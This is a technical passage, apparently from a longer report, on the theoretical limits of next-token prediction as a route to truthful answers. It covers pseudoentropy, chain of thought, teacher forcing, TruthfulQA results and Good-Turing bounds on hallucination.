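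Their condition for success compares two kinds of uncertainty. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a text really is. If a text gives the product of two different primes and then the primes themselves, the first prime listed has only one bit of entropy, because it must be one of two numbers. But to an observer who can't factor the product, at least some of that prime's digits look much less certain. Next-block pseudoentropy measures this apparent uncertainty. It is the sum, over all positions, of the most entropy the next token could have without any efficient test being able to tell it from the real one. The gap is this sum minus the true entropy of the whole text.

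An efficient left-to-right sampler can come close to a distribution if and only if this gap is small. This follows from a 2012 result in cryptography by Vadhan and Zheng, which Arnon and colleagues turned into a precise statement about token sequences. When the gap is large, the sampler fails because of the distribution and the order in which tokens are written, so better training can't fix it.

A small private memory doesn't help much. Arnon and colleagues studied samplers that pass k bits of hidden notes from each step to the next, and showed how to replace such a sampler with one that has no notes. At each position, the new sampler reruns the earlier steps many times, keeps the notes from runs that match the visible text, and uses them to estimate what the notes probably contained. This multiplies the size of the procedure by roughly 2ᵏ, which is about 1,000 for 10 bits. But a 300-digit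 prime takes about 1,000 bits to remember, which makes the factor about 10³⁰¹. Any method that estimates the notes from independent samples has this exponential growth, although Arnon and colleagues did not rule out better methods.

Changing the order of writing can help far more. A system that can insert tokens anywhere can write "89, 97" first and then put their product, "8633", in front. Arnon and colleagues proved a general version using one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying large primes is the standard example, if factoring is as hard as it seems. In their proof, each sample is f(x) followed by x, where f is a one-way function and x is a random string of n bits. Every efficient left-to-right sampler without private memory differs from this distribution by a KL divergence of more than log₂ n bits, while an efficient sampler that can insert tokens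 reproduces it exactly.

Writing from right to left would also work for that example. No fixed order works for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. But Arnon and colleagues constructed a generator whose output a system can write if it chooses where to insert each token as it goes. They also found, under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, that insertion fails for some distributions that an ordinary program can sample easily.

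These results complicate a popular argument that good prediction amounts to good compression, and that compressing text well requires understanding it. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that an efficient next-token model can be turned into an efficient compressor, and the reverse, with a loss of at most two bits per text. However, the compressor must preserve dictionary order, so that earlier texts get earlier codes. Compressing "8633, 89, 97" to "89, 97" and recovering the product by multiplying does not preserve this order. If one-way functions exist, some distributions have a perfect compressor that does not preserve order, while every efficient next-token model of them has an excess loss that grows in proportion to the length of the text. A system could then capture all the structure in a source and still be unable to predict it well from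 left to right.

### What written steps add

In the setting of Arnon and colleagues, the sampler must write only the required text. Today's assistants can often write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before the answer. This makes the factoring task easy, because the system can write 89 and 97 as notes, multiply them, and then reply "8633, 89, 97".

A chain of thought is a form of the hidden-variable model in the table above, and it requires the same kind of computation. To find the exact probability that a system will answer "Yes", one has to add up the probabilities of every chain of thought that leads to "Yes". In practice, people estimate it by running the system many times and counting how often it answers "Yes".

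Written steps also allow more computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same number of sequential operations for every token, however hard the question. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of simple gates, including gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. Under standard conjectures, TC⁰ leaves out many tasks with a long series of steps that each depend on the last, such as following a ball under five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps.

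The task is easy if the transformer writes down where the ball is after each swap, because each step then depends only on the last written position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much more a transformer can compute with different numbers of written steps, given an input of length n.

| Number of written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
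| Proportional to log n | At most problems that need a logarithmic amount of memory |
| Proportional to n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as the cups |
| Proportional to n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proofs of the lower bounds show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To read a certain part of the tape, the transformer uses its attention layers to find the last step that wrote there. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps.

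The proofs use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network, with numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical, since that number can be very large. Most theorems of this kind concern yes-or-no decisions about finished strings. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) instead examines transformers that assign next-token probabilities. The earlier results mostly carry over, although some kinds of transformer can do slightly more when they work token by token. One idealised kind, in which each attention head looks at a single position, still cannot handle parity (whether a string contains an even number of ones).

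A chain of thought does not make every problem easy. If a user supplies the product of two 300-digit primes and asks for the factors, writing out intermediate steps won't help unless someone finds an efficient method of factoring. A wise person with pen and paper would have the same difficulty. But if the truthful agent behind Q reaches its answers by a polynomial-time procedure, then under Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions, some transformer can follow that procedure in a polynomial number of written steps. So the results about left-to-right writing are a serious objection to a predictor that must answer at once, but a much weaker one to a predictor that can write out its reasoning first.

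### Learning the steps

A network that can carry out a procedure still has to learn it. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) showed that even linear next-token predictors, which are far less powerful than transformers, can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if they train on chains of thought that contain the steps. This works because the chains of thought break a hard function into steps that are each easy to predict. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens required the function's length complexity.

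For the cups, the training text would contain the position of the ball after every swap. Someone has to write out these intermediate steps, and ordinary writing omits many of them. Authors publish a proof without the failed attempts, and a doctor's letter may give the diagnosis without the alternatives the doctor considered. Malach's theorem gives no reason to think that a predictor would recover the missing steps from the finished text.

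Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small task in which training on finished answers fails. The prompt describes a map with a centre and several arms, each a chain of numbered points. It lists the links in random order and names the centre and the end point of one arm. The model must write the path from the centre to that end point.

Someone who starts at the end point can solve this without planning. Each point on an arm has only one neighbour closer to the centre, so they can follow the links inward and then reverse the path. But the model has to write the path from the centre outward, and only the first step is hard, because to choose the right arm it must work out in advance where each arm leads.

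Standard training hides this difficulty because it uses teacher-forcing, in which the model always sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Once it can see the first point on the correct arm, it can predict every later point by looking up the next link. It learns this shortcut quickly, and the later points then no longer help it learn to find the right arm. It has to learn the whole search from the first point alone, which is very hard.

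On a map with five arms, each five points long, a model that has learned only the shortcut gets the first point right one time in five. During training it is given the correct path so far, so it gets the other four points right every time and predicts 84 percent of the tokens correctly overall. When it has to write a path by itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so it reaches the goal only 20 percent of the time. With two arms the figure would be 50 percent, and with twenty it would be 5 percent.

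Bachmann and Nagarajan found this failure in both a transformer and Mamba, a network design that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The model has not learned the right probabilities for the first step, which is a different problem from small errors adding up over a long text. A low average loss can hide the failure because most of the tokens are easy.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's remedy, teacherless training, replaces the correct earlier tokens with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict several points of the path from the map alone. This removes the shortcut, and they report preliminary evidence that it can solve the problem. In later experiments, a network that reads a whole sequence in both directions also managed the task on small maps. *Looking beyond the next token* proposes rearranging the training text, without changing the network, so that information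 about where a passage is going appears earlier.

Failure on the path task shows that ordinary next-token training can fail to learn a distribution that is simple to describe and that the network is able to compute. The appeal to infinite training data in the LessWrong exchange overlooks this possibility, because more finished paths of the same kind would leave the shortcut in place. The task is artificial, and failing it doesn't mean that large models can't plan.

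### Questions that no program can settle

Some critics claim that computability theory makes false answers unavoidable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. To apply this to a language model, suppose a program asks the model, "Will this program ever stop?" The program runs forever if the model answers "Yes" and stops if it gives any other answer, so both "Yes" and "No" would be false.

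Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used a related argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They count a model as hallucinating whenever its output differs from the correct output for the prompt. For any list of models that a program could print out, we can define the correct answer to question n so that it differs from the answers of the first n models. Every model on the list is then wrong about infinitely many questions, so no such list contains a model that is right about every possible set of facts. These questions are still decidable, because a program that isn't on the list could run the first n models and work out the correct answer.

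The proof is sound, but it has little to do with next-token prediction. It applies equally to a system that composes whole answers in advance, and to a human being if a computer could in principle simulate the brain. It also doesn't establish how often the failures would occur, since a model could be wrong about infinitely many questions that nobody will ever ask.

More importantly, the conclusion depends on counting "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists, although a truthful agent may give that reply. If the model in Turing's example answers "I don't know", the program stops, and the model has asserted nothing false. A cautious agent could say that a program stops only after watching it stop, say that it runs forever only after finding a proof, and otherwise decline to answer. This agent would always miss some truths, but it would never state a falsehood about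 whether a program stops. An agent that declined every question would be equally truthful but useless, so we also need to know how many questions an agent can answer, and the undecidability proofs set no useful limit on that.

Giving odds is harder than declining to answer. Suppose an agent sees that the product of two large primes ends in 3 and must give odds on the last digit of the first prime. If it can't factor the product, it can reasonably give 1, 3, 7 and 9 a probability of 0.25 each. These odds would be well calibrated over many such products, but they are not coherent, because the product determines the two primes and so rules out at least two of those digits. For example, 8633 is 89 × 97, so the correct odds are 0.5 for 7 and 0.5 for 9. Perfect coherence would require the agent to know every logical consequence of what it has read. If factoring is hard, no efficient agent can do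 that, whether or not it writes one token at a time.

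## What a perfect predictor of human text would say

If none of these limits applied, and training lowered a network's average log loss as far as possible, the network would give every next token its probability in the corpus distribution, P. It would answer correctly as often as the corpus's writers do and repeat each of their mistakes as often as they make it.

### Why the loss is lowest at P

Take one opening. Let pᵢ be the probability that token i comes next in the source, and mᵢ the probability that the model gives it. The average log loss is −Σ pᵢ ln mᵢ, where Σ means the sum over all tokens. It splits into two parts:

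−Σ pᵢ ln mᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ)

The first part is the entropy of the source, which no model can change. The second is a KL divergence, this time averaged over text from the source. It can't be negative, because ln x is never greater than x − 1 and equals it only when x is 1. If every token has some chance of appearing,

−Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) = Σ pᵢ ln(mᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(mᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ mᵢ − Σ pᵢ = 0

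So the divergence is at least zero, and it is zero only if mᵢ = pᵢ for every token. In the lightning example, using the truthful agent's probabilities would add 2.13 to the source's entropy of 0.90. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the same result holds for whole texts.

This proof does not depend on whether the text is true. Even if a network had an internal signal that separated true claims from popular ones, using it would lower the log loss only where it helped to predict what people write. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has claimed that prediction and truth eventually diverge. For the lightning question, they diverge as soon as the model has learned how common the proverb is.

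A predictor that matches P is perfectly calibrated about text, but it is calibrated about the world only where what people write matches what happens. In a careful weather diary, for example, the word "rain" appears on rainy days, so the probability of that word is also a forecast of rain. But people repeat the proverb that lightning never strikes the same place twice regardless of where lightning strikes, so the probability of those words is not a forecast of lightning.

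*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) cites two kinds of research on calibration. Some studies compare a model's confidence with how often its answers are correct, and another compares it with how often people report the thing in question. That study found that confidence was well calibrated for common judgments but systematically biased for rare ones. A model could do well on either measure and badly on the other.

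### How often it would be wrong

If 70 percent of authors answer a question correctly, a predictor that samples from P gives a wrong answer 30 percent of the time. At temperature zero, it always gives the most common answer, which in this case is correct. But if 60 percent of authors share a misconception, such as that lightning never strikes the same place twice, it repeats the misconception every time.

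These figures assume that everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the predictor can give the right answer at temperature zero even when most authors are wrong.

| What the authors write | Errors at temperature 1 | Errors at temperature 0.5 | Errors at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, 30% share one mistake | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 40% right, 60% share one mistake | 60% | 69% | 100% |
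| 40% right, 60% divided equally among three mistakes | 60% | 43% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature therefore works like taking a vote. This helps with slips, such as misremembered dates, because people get them wrong in different directions. It makes answers worse when the errors are proverbs or urban legends, because people copy those from one another.

At temperature zero, a perfect predictor picks the most likely next token. It can therefore give a false answer even when most authors know the true one, because they may begin the true answer with different words. Suppose 70 percent of authors know that lightning can strike the same place twice, but 28 percent begin with "Yes", 22 percent with "It" and 20 percent with "Often". If the other 30 percent all begin with "No", the predictor picks "No".

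At temperature zero, a predictor of P can be more accurate than the typical author because it gives the most common answer, which leaves out mistakes that only a minority make. Suppose each author gets 70 out of 100 questions right, but they miss different questions, so that 70 percent of authors get each question right. The most common answer is then right on all 100. The predictor still repeats the errors that most authors share.

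### The prompt as evidence about the author

The figure of 70 percent lumps together people who know a subject and people who don't. P is a mixture of authors, and the probability of an answer is a weighted average over them:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(author | prompt) × P(answer | author, prompt)

The sum is over authors, or kinds of author. The first factor weights each author by the posterior probability that they wrote the prompt, so changing the prompt changes the weights.

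Suppose that 20 percent of the authors who discuss lightning are informed and always answer correctly. The other 80 percent are right a quarter of the time, so 40 percent of all answers are right, as in the original example. If the question follows a technical term that informed authors use 20 times as often as the others, the odds that the author is informed rise from 20:80 to 400:80, or 5 to 1. The probability of a correct answer becomes 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/4, or about 88 percent.

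Other clues lower the odds that the author is informed. If the prompt contains a spelling mistake that informed authors make only a quarter as often as others, those odds fall to 1 to 16, and the probability of a correct answer falls to about 29 percent. A perfect predictor has to make this adjustment because sloppy questions on the web tend to come with sloppy answers. A person with a real question and poor spelling would therefore get worse advice.

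Once the model's own reply is part of the text, it also becomes evidence about the author. In this example, a wrong first answer shows that the author is uninformed, so the chance of a correct answer to a second question of the same kind drops from 40 percent to 25 percent. A correct first answer raises it to about 63 percent. A predictor that has made one mistake will therefore tend to keep writing as someone who makes mistakes, even if it predicts the text perfectly.

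The mixture formula is exact for P, because somebody (or some program) wrote each text. A network doesn't have to contain anything like a list of authors, but its probabilities must be the same as if it had averaged over them. A good prompt can't supply knowledge that none of the authors had. The average can't be more accurate than its most accurate member, so if everyone who wrote a relevant page believes the proverb, sampling from P will produce the proverb under any of the prompts they would have written.

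### What the text leaves out

Inference about the author is also limited because the text may not contain the facts that matter. Someone who writes "The meeting went well" may be reporting a success or flattering a manager, and a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell which. *The Need for an External Observer Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap* (Corielli, 2026) formalizes this limit.

Corielli separates three distributions. The full process is the probability of the next token given the text and everything else that shaped it: the facts, the writer's beliefs and aims, and the situation. The text-only law, which this report calls P, averages the full process over those other factors, weighted by how likely they are given the text. The third distribution is what a particular model has learned. Better training can bring the model closer to P, but the gap between P and the full process remains.

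A small example shows how large the gap can be. A source writes zeros and ones either by strictly alternating them or by tossing a fair coin for each symbol, and the reader can't see which. Suppose the two methods are equally likely at the start, the source never switches between them (in Corielli's version it can), and the text so far is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A coin would produce those four changes in a row only one time in 16, so the odds favor alternation by 16 to 1. The ideal predictor gives the next symbol, 1, a probability of 16/17 + 1/17 × 1/2, or about 97 percent. If the source is a coin, the correct probability is 50 percent.

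Corielli calls the result "false authority", since the predictor is very confident about something completely random. More training wouldn't help, because 97 percent is the correct probability given the text. "Overconfident" is a misleading description because the forecast is calibrated. When those five symbols appear, the next one is 1 about 97 percent of the time. The forecast is badly wrong only in the one case in 17 where a coin happened to alternate. A doctor who hasn't seen the scan can likewise give a probability that is calibrated across patients but badly wrong for a particular one.

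Raising the temperature doesn't restore the missing fact. At a temperature of 2, the predictor's 97 percent becomes 85 percent, still far from a coin's 50 percent. If the source does alternate, the predictor's errors rise from 3 percent to 15 percent.

Outside evidence, such as a search result, an instrument reading or a human check, can help. In Corielli's model, a signal identifies the right regime with probability γ. When the text favors the wrong regime, a correct signal reverses the odds only if γ is greater than the probability the predictor gave that regime from the text alone, which here is 16/17, or 94 percent. If a 90 percent reliable signal indicates a coin, the predictor still gives alternation a 64 percent probability. With a 97 percent reliable signal, that falls to 33 percent, and it reaches zero only if the signal is never wrong.

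This threshold follows from Bayes' rule, so a sensible person would weigh the signal the same way. Corielli's other condition, that the predictor must have learned to treat the signal as evidence, is more specific to language models. A lab result pasted into a prompt may settle a question for a chemist but make little difference to a model whose training text never connected such results with what people wrote next.

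Text can carry a good deal of information about facts and intentions, as the five symbols did, and a long document usually carries much more than a short one. The argument is strongest when text often leaves out the fact that would settle the question. Text rarely leaves out the capital of France, but a request for advice about a marriage often omits the deciding fact because it gives only one spouse's account.

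### Consistent authors, inconsistent verdicts

Averaging over authors has another effect, even if each author is perfectly logical. Suppose three authors have views on two claims, p and q, and on the combined claim "p and q".

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author B | Yes | No | No |
| Author C | No | Yes | No |
| Share saying yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Majority verdict | Yes | Yes | No |

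Each author is consistent, but one majority accepts p, another accepts q and a third rejects "p and q". Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It can arise whenever people vote separately on three or more claims that are inconsistent only when taken together.

The shares are coherent as probabilities, because an average of coherent sets of probabilities is always coherent. A person who thinks that A, B and C each have a one-third chance of being right should hold these probabilities. The answers become inconsistent when each probability is turned into a yes or a no. A predictor of P at temperature zero does this if someone asks the three questions in separate conversations. Sampling doesn't avoid the problem, since separate samples with these probabilities contradict one another about 48 percent of the time.

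The contradiction disappears within a single conversation. Once the text contains "yes" to both p and q, only author A could have written it, so the predictor gives "p and q" a probability of 1. A perfect predictor would therefore be as consistent within one text as the authors are, but could still contradict itself across texts.

Betz and Richardson tested whether trained networks aggregate judgments in this way. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranked some of 200 items, as one might rank tennis players by height, and wrote texts in a tiny artificial language whose sentences compare two items. The authors wrote only what they believed, including simple arguments such as "x is taller than y, y is taller than z, so x is taller than z". Betz and Richardson trained a new transformer on each society's 101,000 texts. These networks learned to fill in blanks as well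 as to continue texts, so they were not pure next-token predictors. To measure a network's belief about two items, the researchers blanked out the relation between them and recorded the probability that the network gave to "taller".

The network's probability was close to the share of authors who agreed when more than two thirds of the authors had a view they could express, with a mean squared difference between 0.010 and 0.024. The difference was much larger, mostly between 0.12 and 0.20, when no author had such a view. Some networks also broke the rule that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C, in up to one in five of the cases tested. Networks tended to break this rule more when their authors' votes also broke it (a correlation of 0.54).

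However, the test for breaking the rule is stricter than probability theory. It takes three claims that can't all be true and counts a violation if the probabilities of the two least likely add up to more than 1. For p, q and "not both p and q", the three authors above give probabilities of 2/3 each, which are coherent but count as a violation. So the rate of one in five measures how often a network's probabilities clash when treated as beliefs to accept or reject, not how often they are incoherent.

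Betz and Richardson then tried to reduce the violations by training each network on texts it had generated. At each of 600 steps, they prompted a network with claims that it rated as likely, had it generate texts from them, and kept those it rated as most probable. They blanked out the relations in the sentences of these texts and trained the network to fill them in. In diverse societies of 15 authors who could express only some of their beliefs, violations fell from about 15 percent to under 4 percent. Further training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable improvement.

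The likely reason is that the networks had learned how arguments go as well as which claims are popular. In the example with three authors, a network that starts from p and q will write "so p and q", even though it gave that claim a probability of only 1/3. Training on that sentence raises the probability. If p and q each have probability 2/3, "p and q" can coherently have any probability from 1/3 to 2/3. The network can therefore move to 0.6, for example, which makes all three verdicts yes.

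Two of the three authors reject that conclusion, and one of them may be right. If B is right, the network has removed a contradiction by adopting a false belief. The experiment couldn't detect this because its simulated world contained only opinions about a ranking and no facts. The repair also moves the network away from P, whose log loss it had learned to minimise. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that it remains open whether large models trained on natural language contradict themselves for the same reason, but they give an example that fits. XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

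### TruthfulQA and what became of it

If training rewards popular errors, a better predictor should repeat more of them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this in *TruthfulQA* with 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They discarded those that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

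The researchers counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed, and they scored informativeness separately. The models answered at temperature zero. The best of them, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58 percent of questions and both truthful and informative on 21 percent. A person with internet access scored 94 percent and 87 percent on the same measures. Changing the prompt affected how often GPT-3 was truthful but not how often it was both truthful and informative, which suggests that encouraging truthfulness mainly made it more cautious.

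Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it will shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, the largest gave the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. We would expect such answers from the mixture of authors, since people who write about smashed mirrors or rules for robots are often writing about superstition or fiction.

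There is fairly good evidence that the larger models had learned the falsehoods from text, rather than failing because of how the questions were worded. When Lin, Hilton and Evans changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The researchers had selected many of these questions for their difficulty, but larger models also did worse on them in GPT-Neo/J, a family of models that had played no part in the selection. Small models did, however, gain some of their advantage by saying little.

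The trend did not last. In January 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin) reported that the highest-scoring models were now often the most capable ones, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new two-choice version. Post-training explains part of this, but Evans and colleagues noted that scores also seemed to rise with size among base models. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability.

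The rise in base models' TruthfulQA scores doesn't contradict the proof about log loss, because the proof concerns only the optimum, and errors need not increase steadily as models approach it. A better predictor learns more misconceptions, but it also becomes better at recognising when a question comes from a text that corrects them. The training text may have changed too, because developers now choose it differently and the web has accumulated years of discussion about TruthfulQA. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) mentions evidence that the benchmark has leaked into training data. Nobody has established how much each of these contributed to the rise.

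High scores on the multiple-choice versions are also hard to interpret. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that simple rules could in theory score 79.6 percent on the original version without seeing the questions. For example, if two options are paraphrases of each other, neither can be the only correct one. Evans and colleagues introduced the two-choice version in response. They found that nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, which suggests that the models had not relied much on such tricks.

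The new version also contains clues to which answers are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy without seeing the questions. One reason is that 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones, according to the project's web page. That is partly unavoidable, because the right reply to a misconception is often "No". Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which a small language model, trained on the answer choices alone, reached 83 percent. Some of that accuracy may come from real knowledge, since one can tell without reading the question that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack.

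These criticisms apply to multiple-choice scores. The 2021 finding rested mainly on human judgments of answers the models wrote, so it still holds for the models of that time.

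## What training on true text alone would achieve

Models learn the misconceptions tested in TruthfulQA from text that contains them. If developers could delete every false sentence from the training data, a predictor would no longer learn that lightning never strikes the same place twice. The defender of next-token prediction in the LessWrong exchange suggested that the difference between a predictor and a truthful agent might disappear with infinite, truthful training data. With finite data the difference remains, because a model that predicts true text well still has to make up some statements.

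### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. It proves that a well-calibrated base model produces hallucinations of a certain kind at about the rate at which facts of that kind appear exactly once in its training text, even if all of that text is true.

The proof uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose you have read 1,000 sentences, each giving one person's birthday, and want to know how likely the next sentence is to be about someone new. You can estimate this by picking one of the 1,000 at random and treating it as the next sentence. It is about someone new if none of the other 999 mention that person. If 200 of the sentences are about people who appear only once, the chance is about 20 percent. This is the Good-Turing estimate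 of the missing mass, the total probability of everything not yet seen.

Suppose a model is trained on those sentences, and the names of the remaining people appear elsewhere in its training text. About 20 percent of the source's birthday sentences are about people whose birthdays are missing from that text, so about 20 percent of a calibrated model's birthday sentences must be about such people too. For each of them, the model can only pick one of 365 dates at random, so about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9 percent, of its birthday sentences will be false.

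Log loss pushes the model to produce these sentences because it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the source's. A model that only repeated sentences from its training data would never state a false birthday, but its loss would be infinite the first time a new sentence appeared.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

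Here n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration is measured on whole statements. The model is perfectly calibrated if, among statements to which it gives the same probability, that probability equals the average probability the source gives them. The bound assumes that each document contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training text. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule predicts them. By contrast, a model can learn to compare numbers from examples, so there is no statistical reason for it to get "17 < 252395" wrong.

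Birthdays illustrate the idea well but don't fit this bound. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82, which more than cancels a rate of 0.20. Birthdays also violate the assumption of equal likelihood, since learning one person's birthday rules out 364 other statements. The bound works better for facts with enormously many false alternatives, such as Kalai and Vempala's example of who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. They also give a version with weaker assumptions, but *Innovation* (2026) points out that it guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

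The theorem doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. If half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch that no other post mentions, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches should be false. But the title of a published article usually appears many times, on the author's web page and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason for models to invent references, even though invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. They suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible.

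### Generating statements and judging them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a more general bound by comparing two tasks: producing valid statements and recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. Consider a test in which half the items come from the training source, so they are all valid, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test if we mark a statement "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "invalid" otherwise. The bound is

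error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements marked valid and the total the source gives them. If δ isn't zero, just scaling those probabilities up or down could lower the model's log loss, so training tends to make δ small.

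To see why the bound holds, suppose the test marks a fraction f of all errors as valid. The model gives each of these errors a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have a probability of at least f. Suppose the test also marks a fraction m of the source's text as invalid. The model then gives statements marked invalid a total probability of at least m − δ. Each of these statements has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, and the rest must be errors. Adding the probabilities of the two groups of errors gives an error rate of at least f + m − |V|/|E| − δ. Errors and valid statements each make up half the test, so f + m is twice the share of items misjudged, which gives the bound.

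In the birthday example, suppose the model's probabilities classify every seen birthday as valid and every unseen one as invalid. Then f is close to 0 and m is 0.20, so the test misclassifies 10 percent of the items. Doubling this and subtracting 1/364 gives an error rate of at least 19.7 percent for a calibrated model.

Kalai and colleagues also proved a version for question answering that allows "I don't know" as a reply. For birthdays, this version replaces Kalai and Vempala's troublesome third term with 2/364. If 20 percent of 100 million training examples concern people whose birthdays appear once, a calibrated model will almost certainly get at least 18 percent of its answers wrong. They describe an efficient way to build a calibrated model that gets no more than about 20.1 percent wrong, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

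The comparison with judging also covers other causes of error. A trigram model, which sees only the last two words, can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She lost it" and half with "He lost it", it will get at least half of them wrong, however many true sentences it has read. The general bound doesn't depend on producing text token by token, so it would also apply to a system that composed whole statements at once, if it had to match the source's distribution.

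### Models that say "I don't know"

A model can escape the bound by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts text very poorly. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread, but Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that hallucination isn't inevitable.

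True text in which people admit ignorance shows what the writers didn't know, which may be very different from what is missing from the model's training data. Training on such text may therefore not teach a predictor to abstain when it lacks evidence. People who write about a colleague's birthday usually know the date. If they give a date 99 times out of 100 and write "I don't know" once, a predictor trained on their text will also give a date 99 times out of 100, even for a colleague whose birthday was not in that text. A truthful agent with the same evidence would say that it didn't know. So P and Q can differ widely even when every sentence in the source is true.

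The model's probabilities may still contain the information it needs to abstain. For an unknown birthday, the probability is spread over 365 dates, while for Einstein's it is concentrated on one. A rule that gave a date only when its probability exceeded 90 percent would stop most of the guessing. Ordinary sampling has no such rule, and at temperature zero it picks the most probable date even if the others are almost as probable.

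Post-training could teach the model to follow such a rule, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right is better than abstaining. Developers who choose training methods by benchmark scores will therefore tend to end up with models that guess.

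"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score at t = 0.5 | Expected score at t = 0.9 |
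|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |

The arithmetic shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of today's hallucination results from it. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both kinds of scoring and compare them. A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model estimates accurately how likely it is to be right, and post-training can make those estimates worse. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test were well calibrated before reward training and much less so afterwards.

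### Learning from an endless supply of true statements

If the source never changes, adding more text eventually reveals every fact with a positive probability, so the missing mass shrinks toward zero, though perhaps slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant share of the distinct items appear only once, however large the collection grows. Their proof also assumes that the world doesn't change, but new people are born every day.

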